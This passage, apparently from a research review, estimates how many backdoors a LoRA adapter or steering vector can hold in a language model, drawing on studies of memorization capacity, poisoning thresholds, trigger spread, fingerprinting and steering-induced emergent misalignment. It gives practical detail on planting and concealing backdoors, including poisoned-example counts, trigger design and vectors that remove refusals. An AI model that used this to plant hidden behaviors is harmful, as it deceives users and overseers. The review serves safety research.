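Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. Repetition increased how much of an eight-digit secret the adapter stored, from 4.5 of its 26.4 bits when it appeared once in the training set to 18.9 when it appeared 4 times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. The adapter was far from full, since all 36 eight-digit secrets total about 950 bits and an adapter with 2.2 million parameters can hold over 4 million at 2 bits per parameter.

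Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets. Tan and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones, so the model can learn an answer only by first producing it. For each of the two-digit secrets that appeared most often, the model wrote 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were right. It never produced an eight-digit secret.

GRPO does store answers that the model already gives often. On three-digit addition, which the base model mostly gets right, it stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, compared with about 193 for supervised training at the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore a poor way to plant an arbitrary password, but it may still work for behaviors the model already produces, such as agreeing with the user.

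The comparison covers two artificial tasks and one small base model. Tan and colleagues also point out that their measure shows what an adapter has stored, not what an attacker could extract from it. This limit matters less for backdoors than for leaks of private data, because whoever plants a backdoor knows its trigger.

### From stored bits to exact recall

Bits can be spread thinly over many items, none of which the model can repeat correctly. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied this with adapters on two models of 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They measured ΔL, the amount by which training lowers the average loss per token, for texts of different lengths ℓ and adapters of different ranks r. The results fit a formula they call the Parametric Memory Law:

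ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive, and all four constants depend on the model and the data. Memorization improves with adapter rank and worsens with text length, following a power law in each. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting, from ordinary documents to random tokens. It applies only to texts that the adapter has not yet memorized well, because Xu and colleagues excluded those with a loss of 0.69 or less.

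A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a token probability of 1/2. Above that probability, the token is the most likely one, so a model that always picks the most likely token will get it right. Below it, the model may pick a different token, and one wrong token often makes everything after it wrong. Some adapters had an average loss near zero but still got almost none of the text right, because a few tokens stayed below 1/2 even at higher ranks. In one set of tests, a single position accounted for 28% of all failures. Such errors would matter a lot for a payload such as an exact account number, and very little for one such as answering in French.

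In Tan and colleagues' test, a token predicted with probability 1/2 has 10 of its 11 bits stored, so reliable recall requires storing about 91% of the bits. The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 93% of the bits in 1,600 sequences, or 1.91 bits per parameter. With 3,200 sequences, it stored more in total, 2.22 bits per parameter, but only 54% of the bits in the sequences. A capacity slightly below 2 bits per parameter is therefore more realistic if most of the stored items must be recalled reliably.

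Xu and colleagues also trained adapters to recall phone numbers from names, a task close to storing many triggers, each with a different payload. A rank-64 adapter on the MLP of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B recalled every number exactly, in phone books of up to about 8,000 entries. This required a training method that concentrates on tokens the model has not yet learned; ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59% across the same phone books. If each number has ten random digits, as the token counts suggest, the largest book holds about 270,000 bits of phone numbers. Xu and colleagues did not thoroughly assess how this training affected the model's other abilities.

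### Side effects before the adapter is full

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, also looked at other abilities. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct new facts with a rank-1 adapter on its MLP layers. The model learned 500 facts with 100% reliability and 3,000 with 98%, a shortfall they attributed to too little training. Based on the model's published dimensions, this adapter has about 1.8 million parameters, so it could store about 3.5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Even at a generous 100 bits per fact, 3,000 facts would use less than a tenth of that capacity.

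The damage appeared much earlier. Before training, the model declined to answer about 15% of the test questions, usually because it could not find or verify the information. After learning only ten facts, it never declined. It also began to give the same answer to unrelated questions. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, while the original model's most frequent answer came up 661 times. Of the 2,732 questions that the original model always got right, the trained model got 409 wrong every time.

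Training on more facts did not always cause more damage. The number of forgotten questions was 392 after 50 facts, slightly lower than after ten. The damage seems to come more from narrow training data, and perhaps from how hard the adapter was trained, than from a lack of space. Mixing in paraphrases, or facts already stored in the model, helped on some measures and hurt on others.

Side effects like these can limit a hidden behavior more than storage does. A user who never finds the trigger may still notice that the model answers "Alençon" to everything. A careful producer would test for such problems before publishing, so their absence is weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

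### How much fits in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a single vector to make a frozen model reproduce a chosen text. They placed the vector in front of the input, where the first token's embedding would normally be. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector of 4,096 numbers, with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

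The model could predict much of that text without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the text with the vector. The vector saved about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, although the random texts were only about half as long. That is 1.1 or 1.2 bits per number in the vector, or about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the file. The total grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens.

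Kuratov and colleagues measured this accuracy while giving the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicted the next one. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model write the text from the vector alone. Average accuracy for the 1,568-token texts then fell from 99.96% to about 40%, with some texts nearly perfect and others almost entirely wrong. The few errors tended to come at the very start and threw off everything that followed. Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by adding the text to the vector one token at a time and moving on only when the model could reproduce everything so far. Their vectors held 1,438 tokens on average without any errors, and about 4,400 bits, so the original claim about capacity holds up fairly well under a stricter test.

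But a vector this full interferes with the model's other work. Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%, even though the vector encoded the same passage that the model could already read. When the model had to write out answers to exam questions, accuracy dropped almost to zero. A random vector in the same place did hardly any harm.

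Prompt tuning also trains vectors that go in front of the input, but in Tan and colleagues' test it stored only 0.19 bits per number, about a sixth of the figure for cramming. Their tiny base model and harder task probably explain most of the gap. How much a vector can hold depends strongly on the model that reads it. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layer, one vector held 119 tokens, compared with 625 for the first eight layers and 774 for the whole model. As for the task, a crammed vector has to produce only one text, while the tuned prompt had to store 64 sequences and use the tokens so far to tell which one to continue. A set of backdoors has to do something similar, so 0.19 bits per number may be the better guide to how many would fit, though it comes from a single run.

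These vectors enter at the input and occupy a position of their own, so none of them is a steering vector in the usual sense. A steering vector added halfway through a model has fewer layers after it to decode its contents, so it should store less information if depth matters as much as Tarasov and colleagues found.

### Calling up an ability the model already has

Many payloads need very little new information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an adapter can be and still improve a model's math. Their method, TinyLoRA, generates a few random changes along the strongest directions in each weight matrix and keeps them fixed. Training sets only the scale of each change, and all the matrices can share the same scales, so an adapter can be a single number.

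Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised training at the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training has to absorb every detail of the example answers, whereas a reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit. This also explains Tan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning did not store secrets. Reinforcement learning adds little information, which makes it poorly suited to storing a password but useful when the adapter has almost no room.

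They think this worked because the model already had the knowledge and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Some of the gain may be even more superficial. In a second set of tests, the same model scored 88% on the word problems before any training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 92%. The improvement was more convincing on harder problems, where the average over six math tests rose from 40% to 50%, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

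Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried adapters of one to eight parameters on ten models, using both reinforcement learning and a gradient-free search method. The gains were clearest on Qwen2.5 and small on several other families. All of this work is on math, so it does not show that 13 parameters could make a model flatter its users or favor some country.

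Still, 13 parameters can store little new content. At 2 bits per parameter, they would hold 26 bits, about enough for one of Tan and colleagues' eight-digit secrets. If a backdoor's payload draws on something the base model can already do, most of the storage it needs is probably for recognizing the trigger. A broad disposition has no trigger to recognize, so it might need very little storage.

### From bits to triggers and payloads

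The following estimate is an original, unpublished calculation that no experiment has tested. Tan and colleagues report that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

The adapter has to store only enough about each trigger to keep ordinary text from setting off a payload. Suppose a long list of arbitrary triggers may misfire, as a whole, on one in a million ordinary inputs. The theoretical minimum is then log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits per trigger. A payload of one token, chosen freely from a vocabulary of about 130,000, takes another 17 bits.

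The table gives the number of pairs for three kinds of payload. The last column gives the count for a single vector of 4,096 numbers, using the same bits per pair and a capacity of 0.19 to 1.1 bits per number.

| Payload | Bits per pair | Pairs in the adapter | Pairs in one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight existing behaviors | 20 + 3 = 23 | 3.5 million | 30 to 200 |
| Any one token | 20 + 17 = 37 | 2 million | 20 to 120 |
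| 64 random tokens, as in Tan and colleagues' test | 20 + 704 = 724 | 110,000 | 1 to 6 |

The misfire rate has little effect on these figures. If ordinary text could set off a payload only once in a billion inputs, each trigger would need 10 more bits, and the adapter would still hold about 1.7 million one-token pairs. The number of bits stored per parameter matters more. At the 3.4 that Tan and colleagues measured for rank 16 on their small model, the adapter would hold 3.7 million pairs, and at the 0.8 from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* it would hold fewer than 900,000. Nobody has measured bits per parameter on a 7-billion-parameter model.

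Real adapters should hold fewer arbitrary pairs than this. An adapter that people want to download has to do its advertised job, which uses some of its capacity. It also has to leave the model's other behavior intact, whereas the adapters in the capacity tests were trained only to memorize, with no penalty for damaging the model's ordinary writing. Pletenev and colleagues saw obvious damage with an adapter less than a tenth full, and the crammed vectors did even more harm.

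Training would also be slow. Tan and colleagues' adapter stored about 90% of the bits after three passes over a training set with 16 copies of each eight-digit secret. At that rate, two million pairs would require three passes over 32 million examples, although training designed for the purpose could probably use fewer.

The number of behaviors that fit can be higher than this estimate, which assumes that every trigger and every payload is arbitrary and so needs the most bits. Triggers that share a payload need fewer bits, and triggers that follow a rule, like the RFC citations in Lelle's adapter, can add almost none.

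Even if the estimates are far off in either direction, an ordinary adapter probably has enough bits to store several thousand backdoors. Researchers have planted 24,576 fingerprints in one model, each a harmless pair of trigger and response. That is about 1% of the number estimated for one-token payloads.

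## Experiments that plant and count triggers

### Ownership fingerprints

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted those 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B. A fingerprint lets a model's owner find out whether an online service is running a copy of the model. The owner sends the service a secret text, called the key, and checks whether the expected response comes back. Owners want many fingerprints because each check can expose a key, which the service can then block. An owner who gives copies to several companies also needs a different set for each.

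Each fingerprint pairs a key, 16 tokens of ordinary English, with a one-token response. Earlier schemes stopped at about 100 fingerprints because adding more damaged the model, not because it lacked room. When ordinary sentences are paired with random tokens, the model must learn answers that make no sense in context, and its scores on standard tests drop significantly beyond 256 fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues chose responses to which the model already gave a small probability, 1.4% on average, so each fingerprint required a smaller change. They report no significant drop in the average score on six standard tests, even with 24,576 fingerprints.

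The choice of response makes a large difference even at 1,024 fingerprints. With two precautions that keep the model close to its original state, the average score was 61.1 for the unlikely but sensible responses and 55.8 for random ones. Without the precautions, the scores were 58.0 and 43.5. Keys made of random tokens also do little harm, and less than natural-looking keys, because ordinary text never resembles them. However, a service can easily recognize and block random keys.

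About 99% of the fingerprints worked at first, whether 1,024 or 4,096 had been planted. Putting a fixed instruction before the key, as many services do, cut this to about 55% unless training had included such instructions.

Nasery and colleagues then trained the models further on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. After this training, 77% of the fingerprints survived when there were 1,024, and more than 60% survived when there were 8,192. The share fell as fingerprints were added, but the total number of survivors kept growing. Adding fingerprints also lowered the average probability of the right response, so more of them were close to being lost. This looks like crowding, but the precautions may be partly responsible, since they keep the model from fully learning each fingerprint. Without them, 97% of the 1,024 survived.

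### What full fine-tuning shows about adapters

These runs didn't use LoRA, so training could change all 8 billion weights, or about 330,000 per fingerprint. A rank-16 adapter for a model of similar size has only about 40 million parameters. The result shows that a transformer can learn a separate response to each of thousands of ordinary sentences and remain useful, but a low-rank adapter might not be able to do the same, because the necessary weight change might have a higher rank than the adapter allows.

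Storage alone should not be the problem. A response with a probability of 1.4% takes about 6 bits to encode, and the earlier estimate assumed 20 bits per trigger. At 26 bits each, all 24,576 fingerprints take about 640,000 bits, less than 1% of what that estimate allows for a rank-16 adapter.

In their experiment closest to an adapter, Nasery and colleagues widened the model's MLP layers and trained only the new weights. With 1,024 fingerprints, this gave better test scores when the additions increased the model's size by 0.1%, or roughly 8 million weights. New neurons are not a low-rank update, but the test suggests that a small add-on can hold a thousand fingerprints.

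Xu, Hong and colleagues provide better evidence. They stored phone books in a rank-64 adapter on one layer, and it recalled about 8,000 entries exactly. Recalling a number from a name is much like producing a response to a trigger. However, the adapter had no advertised task to perform, and the researchers weren't trying to hide the entries.

### How many examples one backdoor takes

Most experiments on adapters plant a single backdoor. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones and trained a rank-16 adapter on each mixture. The poisoned examples were malicious prompts that contained the trigger and were labeled "benign".

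| Poisoned examples | Training runs | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 3 | 31% |
| 20 | 3 | 73% |
| 22 | 3 | 69% |
| 24 | 3 | 94% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% |

The test set had 60 malicious prompts, so 1.7% is a single prompt. The backdoor goes from absent to fully reliable between 10 and 25 poisoned examples, but results in the middle of that range depend heavily on chance. At 22 examples, the standard deviation across runs was 22 percentage points. The runs differed in their poisoned examples, starting weights and training order, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

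The threshold also varies between base models. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, five poisoned examples gave 58% success and 15 were enough for a reliable backdoor, though these were single runs. On Llama-3.2-1B, Lelle trained three adapters with 25 examples each. Two reached about 90% success or more, and the third reached only 30%.

### Clean data can sharpen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that ordinary training data can strengthen a backdoor rather than dilute it. Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that is unrelated to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. An adapter trained on them alone never made the model answer in German.

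Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After this, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists still gave 0%. Even training on 100,000 of Michael's lists alone gave at most 4%.

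The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Earlier work had found that training some models on obsolete bird names makes them write as if they lived in the 19th century. Qwen3-8B did this in 8% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 such examples, all addressed to him, and in 72% when the training data also included 20,000 examples with current bird names for other users. An AI judge scored these answers, and a manual check on another model suggests that it counted too many. A human reader found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 56% of the answers from that model that the judge had counted.

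A third experiment used examples of a model gaming the tests it was given, together with an instruction to do so. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned when the instruction was present, up from 4.3% before training. When matching clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, such as continuing a list of numbers. Training therefore can't tell which of them goes with the new behavior, and it attributes the behavior to the task because the task is the stronger feature. Clean examples have the task without the behavior, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The share of the behavior that training attaches to the trigger is

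L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to tie the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

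The formula also sets an upper limit on L that depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, 400 lists for Michael had no effect, while 500 had some effect. The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help, which was true for the number lists and bird names. But it fails in other cases. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, which the formula rules out.

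A useful adapter normally needs many ordinary examples of its advertised task, and these can provide the contrast. Lelle's adapters had 546, which may partly explain why 25 poisoned examples were enough. Tests that train only on poisoned data could therefore underestimate how many backdoors an adapter would learn in practice.

### Does a lower rank hold fewer backdoors?

Lelle also varied the rank while keeping the number of poisoned examples at 25.

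| Rank | Scale factor a/r | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 100% | 95.4% |

The figures for ranks 8 and 32 are averages of three runs that agreed closely. The rank-16 figure comes from one run, but the three runs with 24 examples averaged 94%, so the difference from rank 8 is probably real. Lelle concludes that a low rank limits an adapter's capacity for backdoors but not for the ordinary task.

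Limited storage capacity is an unlikely explanation. A rank-8 adapter on this base model has about 9 million parameters, which can store about 18 million bits at 2 bits each, and one backdoor with a yes-or-no payload needs only a few dozen bits. Lelle also kept the constant a at 16, so the scale factor a/r was four times as large at rank 8 as at rank 32. The larger factor might help the rank-8 adapters, but it also affects training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

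Every adapter also trained for the same 200 steps, or between five and six passes over the data. Jang, Lee and Ryu found that lower ranks reach the same final loss as higher ones but take longer. Lelle's rank-8 adapters may simply have needed more training, but Lelle did not test this.

Clarke and colleagues got a different result with Gemma-3-4b-it and the German number lists. They tried ranks 1, 4, 8, 16 and 64, and set a to four times the rank to keep the scale factor constant. At every rank, the model answered Michael in German 83% to 94% of the time at its best point in training. They trained these adapters for about 2,300 steps on far more examples than Lelle used. This fits the idea that Lelle's rank-8 adapters stopped training too early, but it isn't proof because the task and model also differed. The results do show that a rank-1 adapter can hold one reliable backdoor, but neither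 experiment shows how rank affects the number of backdoors an adapter can hold.

### How one trigger becomes many

Lelle's adapter was trained to respond to one RFC citation, but it also responded to others. To measure this spread, Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the malicious prompts. After training with 50 poisoned examples, RFC citations without a section number worked 90% of the time, almost as often as those with one. Citations of other standards with the same structure worked only 17% of the time, and a section number alone worked 5% of the time. The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, not to technical citations in general.

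This spread appears only once the backdoor is well established. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorizes the phrase and later learns a simpler rule.

The same data produced a different rule on Llama-3.2-1B, where the two successful adapters responded to any phrase that began with the lowercase letters "per", the first word of the trigger. These phrases set off the payload 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Lelle's control, the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", set it off about as often as the other "per" phrases.

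Lelle also tried a longer trigger made mostly of common words, a claim that an administrator had authorized an override. The backdoor was less reliable, with an average success rate of 79%, and it hardly spread. In one run, changing a single word had little effect, but writing the phrase in capitals cut the success rate from 82% to 42%. Phrases unrelated to the trigger almost never worked.

Lelle can't yet predict how far a trigger will spread, although a rare word in the trigger seems to make the model more likely to rely on that word alone. Because the spread varies so much, the number of working triggers is a poor measure of how much an adapter has stored. The Llama adapter responds to far more phrases than the adapter with the longer trigger, but its rule is probably simpler.

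### Triggers that resemble ordinary phrases

Spread becomes a problem for the attacker when phrases similar to the trigger have a legitimate use. Lyu and colleagues studied this in adapters for image generators that were supposed to draw a car when asked for "a car" and something else, such as a cat, when asked for "a cool car". The two requests are almost the same input to the model but have to produce completely different images.

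In this test, ordinary training on poisoned data reached a success rate of only about 5%, while a purpose-built method reached up to 99.8%. Lyu and colleagues argue that the two goals pull the weights in opposite directions, and that a low-rank update tends to produce smooth changes rather than a sharp distinction between neighboring phrases. Their method, MasqLoRA, avoids this problem by pushing the two phrases apart inside the model.

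MasqLoRA's adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the two image generators in the study, were also nearly twice as large as the ordinary ones (28 million parameters against 15 million). But size is probably not the main reason for the improvement, because the success rate was low again when Lyu and colleagues switched off the part of the method that separates the phrases. When they made that part too strong, requests for a plain car also began to produce cats, which would reveal the backdoor to ordinary users.

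Similar triggers can also reinforce each other when they share a payload. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* tested several triggers with the same payload, including "James Bond" and names close to it in the model's internal representation. When the other triggers were very close to "James Bond", the word "James" alone worked 71% of the time, compared with 43% when they were more distant or when "James Bond" was the only trigger. Similar phrases that need different outputs interfere with each other instead.

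### Several triggers in one model

*LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in adapters, describes two designs with more than one trigger. In an independent multi-trigger design, any one trigger activates the backdoor. In a combined-trigger design, several pieces sit in different parts of the prompt, such as the system's instructions and the user's message, and the backdoor activates only if all of them are present. Splitting a trigger into three pieces makes the backdoor harder to find by chance but doesn't increase the number of behaviors in the adapter.

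The independent designs give more useful evidence about how many triggers a model can hold. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning* infers that its three triggers occupy separate regions inside the model because they worked about as well together as separately. But all three had the same payload, so the output would be right even if the model treated one trigger as another, and the experiment could not detect that kind of interference. These were also full fine-tunes, not low-rank adapters.

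Giving each trigger a different payload makes the test stricter. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use triggers for useful purposes, such as refusing dangerous requests, changing the writing style, identifying the model and unlocking restricted answers. They note that one model could learn several of these behaviors, each with its own trigger. The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* hold eight triggers and eight payloads.

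Clarke and colleagues ran the most direct test of a single adapter. They trained a rank-16 adapter on number lists for five users, each paired with a different language, and repeated the experiment three times. When each name suggested its language, as Pierre suggests French and Juma suggests Swahili, the model responded to each name only in the matching language in every run. Most answers in the other four languages were coherent, but the answers to Juma were repetitive text that a language detector classified as Swahili.

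With common American names, the model learned only German and French. The base model already associates Pierre with French, so learning that pair takes less new information than learning to pair Brian with French. Nasery and colleagues got a similar advantage from using responses that already had some probability.

Clarke and colleagues did not train each American name on its own with the same amount of data, so their results don't support the conclusion that an adapter has room for five easy pairs but only two arbitrary ones. Some languages may be harder to pass on through number lists. In their tests with one trigger, Spanish reached at most 27% and German 46% under the same conditions.

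To look for confusion between the triggers inside the model, they also measured how far each name moved the activations towards each of the five languages. The right language scored highest in all 15 combinations of name and run, but in one of them Swahili, the right one, led by only 0.003, where 1 is the full effect of an instruction to use that language. So triggers can come close to interfering with each other even when their outputs look clearly separate.

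| Source | What was trained | Triggers | Different payloads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Full model, 8 billion parameters | 24,576 | Thousands of single tokens | Little loss on standard tests |
| Xu, Hong and colleagues | Rank-64 adapter on one layer | About 8,000 names | About 8,000 phone numbers | Exact recall |
| Clarke and colleagues | Rank-16 adapter | 5 | 5 languages | All five with matching names, two with ordinary names |
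| *Multi-Trigger Poisoning* | Full models, 2 to 3 billion parameters | 3 | 1 | 88% to 99% success |
| Lelle | Rank-16 adapter | 1 | 1 | Up to 100% success |

We found no study that gradually increases the number of distinct triggers in one adapter and measures when they begin to interfere. Such a study would have to keep the rank, the scale factor and the amount of training per trigger fixed, and count both how often each trigger fails and how often it produces another trigger's payload.

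Lyu and colleagues came closest to plotting success rate against the number of backdoors by loading up to four separate backdoored adapters into the same image generator. For objects, the success rate fell from 99.8% with one adapter to 96.8% with two, 94.5% with three and 91.6% with four. For adapters that imitate an artistic style, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and ordinary images also matched their prompts less well. But each adapter added its own parameters, so the experiment measures how well adapters combine, not how much one adapter can hold.

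The gap between five backdoors and 8,000 phone numbers probably reflects what researchers have tried more than what adapters can hold. Clarke and colleagues tested whether their effect worked for several triggers at once, and had no reason to look for a limit. The phone-book experiments give a rough limit, but only for an adapter that does nothing else. It is still unknown how many backdoors an adapter can hold alongside a real task without visibly damaging its performance on that task. The number could be anywhere between five and 8,000, or possibly higher.

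## Experiments on what one steering vector can do

In theory, a constant steering vector can act as a backdoor, and in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained one that does. They were studying how fine-tuned models infer facts that their training examples only imply, and they started with adapters.

### Adapters that act as steering vectors

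Wang and colleagues trained adapters for Google's Gemma 3 12B on several puzzles of this kind. In one, the training examples give distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and the model has to identify City 12345. In another, the examples show the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model has to describe the function. In a third, the model learns to pick the risky option in invented scenarios that don't label the options as risky or safe, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

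All the adapters had rank 64 and changed only MLP matrices. An adapter on a single matrix in one layer did at least as well on these tests as an adapter on every layer. Wang and colleagues then recorded what the one-layer adapters added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was using only one of the 64 directions available to it.

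The amount the adapter added along that direction could still vary with the input. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues extracted the direction and added it at a fixed strength in place of the adapter. On the function puzzle, this reproduced much of the adapter's effect in the early layers, though less reliably. Vectors they trained directly matched or beat the adapters on all three puzzles. On the city and function puzzles, however, the software added the vector only at the code name's tokens, so it supplied part of the condition itself.

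Gröger and colleagues also matched adapters with constant vectors, but they used one at every layer, while these puzzles needed a vector at only one layer. An adapter's rank is therefore a poor guide to how much it does. A rank-64 adapter may contain little more than a steering vector, at least when it has learned a single concept.

### A backdoor in a constant vector

In a fourth task, the model had to choose the risky option when a trigger was in the prompt and the safe one otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for this and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model chose correctly almost 100% of the time on new examples of the same kind, averaged over four triggers. An adapter did equally well, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether it also used a single direction.

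They think the vector works through attention. At each token, an attention layer computes a query from the activation and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The better the match, the more information the layer copies from that earlier token. If h is the activation at the last token, W_Q is the matrix that produces queries, k_i is the key of token i and m is the length of a key, the score for token i is

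s_i = (W_Q h) · k_i / √m

Adding the steering vector v to h changes the score to

s_i′ = s_i + (W_Q v) · k_i / √m

These formulas leave out the normalization that most models apply first. The vector is constant, but the extra term varies from token to token because the keys differ. It can be large for a trigger token and close to zero for others. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so modest changes in the score have large effects. For example, if a trigger token receives 1% of the attention and its score rises by 3 while the others stay the same, its share rises to 17%.

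The information the layer copies from the trigger token also matters, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it already happens to point towards the risky choice. On this account, the base model can already recognize the trigger and produce the payload, and the vector only connects the two.

To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the queries at the last token with those of the unsteered model. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working, so the vector seems to act by changing what the last token attends to. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not show that the information copied from the trigger token produces the risky choice.

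Betley and colleagues had found that models with such a backdoor can sometimes report having one. Here, models with either the vector or the adapter did worse than the original model on questions about the backdoor, so asking a model whether it has a backdoor is not a reliable check. The near-perfect accuracy applies only to choices between a risky and a safe option, and the trigger might not work in other kinds of conversation.

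If the proposed mechanism is right, it limits the backdoors that one vector can hold. A model has many attention heads, each with its own W_Q, so one vector could make different heads attend to different triggers. But each payload would depend on information that the base model already attaches to its trigger. One vector could therefore hold a few trigger-payload pairs that meet this condition much more easily than a long list of arbitrary pairs. Wang and colleagues did not try to give one vector several payloads.

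### Broad misalignment from a single direction

A vector can also produce a broad disposition with no trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause the effect. The same year, Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors steering a model towards vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. However, Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of other vectors spread little from one subject to another.

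Cao and colleagues took vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code and added them to the original models at two to four neighboring layers. They applied the vectors while the model read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests received an answer that an AI judge rated both harmful and coherent, at a steering strength of 3. Without steering, the original models gave such answers to between 0% and 3% of the requests.

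| Model | Steered layers | Fine-tuned model | Original model with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11–13 of 32 | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11–12 of 32 | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22–25 of 64 | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22–25 of 64 | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 16–19 of 48 | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.6% | 20.4% |

In every model, the vectors caused more harmful behavior than the fine-tuning they came from. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful answers, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

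The rate depended heavily on both steering strength and layer. With vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, it was 0.3% at strength 1, 8.6% at 2, 37.4% at 2.5 and 12.8% at 3. At strength 5 it was zero, but only because the model gave just 4 coherent answers out of 313. At strength 3, steering layers 22–25 gave 33.6%, while steering layers 21–24 gave 14.4%. The main results list 23.3% for what appears to be the same setting at layers 22–25, so differences of about ten points may not be meaningful.

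Cao and colleagues also restricted the vectors to a few of their main directions. The rate was 0% with one direction, 3.8% with two, and 13.4% with ten. This shows only that the strongest direction in the activation changes was not the harmful one. It does not contradict the earlier findings on rank-1 adapters, because the model still received a single vector at each layer.

These tests may not measure emergent misalignment in the original sense. Betley and colleagues tested for it with open-ended questions, and later stressed that a misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues used only direct harmful requests, so their vectors may mainly have made the model less likely to refuse. Although the requests covered 16 categories of harm, a general loss of refusal is better counted as one disposition than as 16 behaviors.

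### How many behaviors are in one vector

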